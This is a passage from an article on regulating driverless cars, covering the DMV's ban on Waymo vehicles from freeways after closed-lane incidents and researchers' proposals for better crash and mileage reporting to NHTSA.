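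Less than a year later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It in effect treated staying out of closed lanes as a minimum requirement that fewer crashes elsewhere could not offset. The ban also shows that a regulator can reverse an earlier approval because of evidence from the road, although the DMV acted only after months of similar incidents.

Regulators could act sooner with better data. IIHS president David Harkey said in July 2026 that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require companies to report their mileage, which most don't publish.

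They also want better crash reports. They argue that NHTSA's database should identify the most complete record of each crash and use the same injury scale as police databases. Companies should no longer be able to redact an entire crash description, and they should report whether the automated system, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. With these changes, researchers could calculate crash rates directly from the downloaded data instead of reading hundreds of descriptions by hand.

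Enforcing minimum requirements such as limits on passing stopped school buses or entering closed lanes would require companies to report how many stopped buses and lane closures their cars encounter, as well as their mileage.
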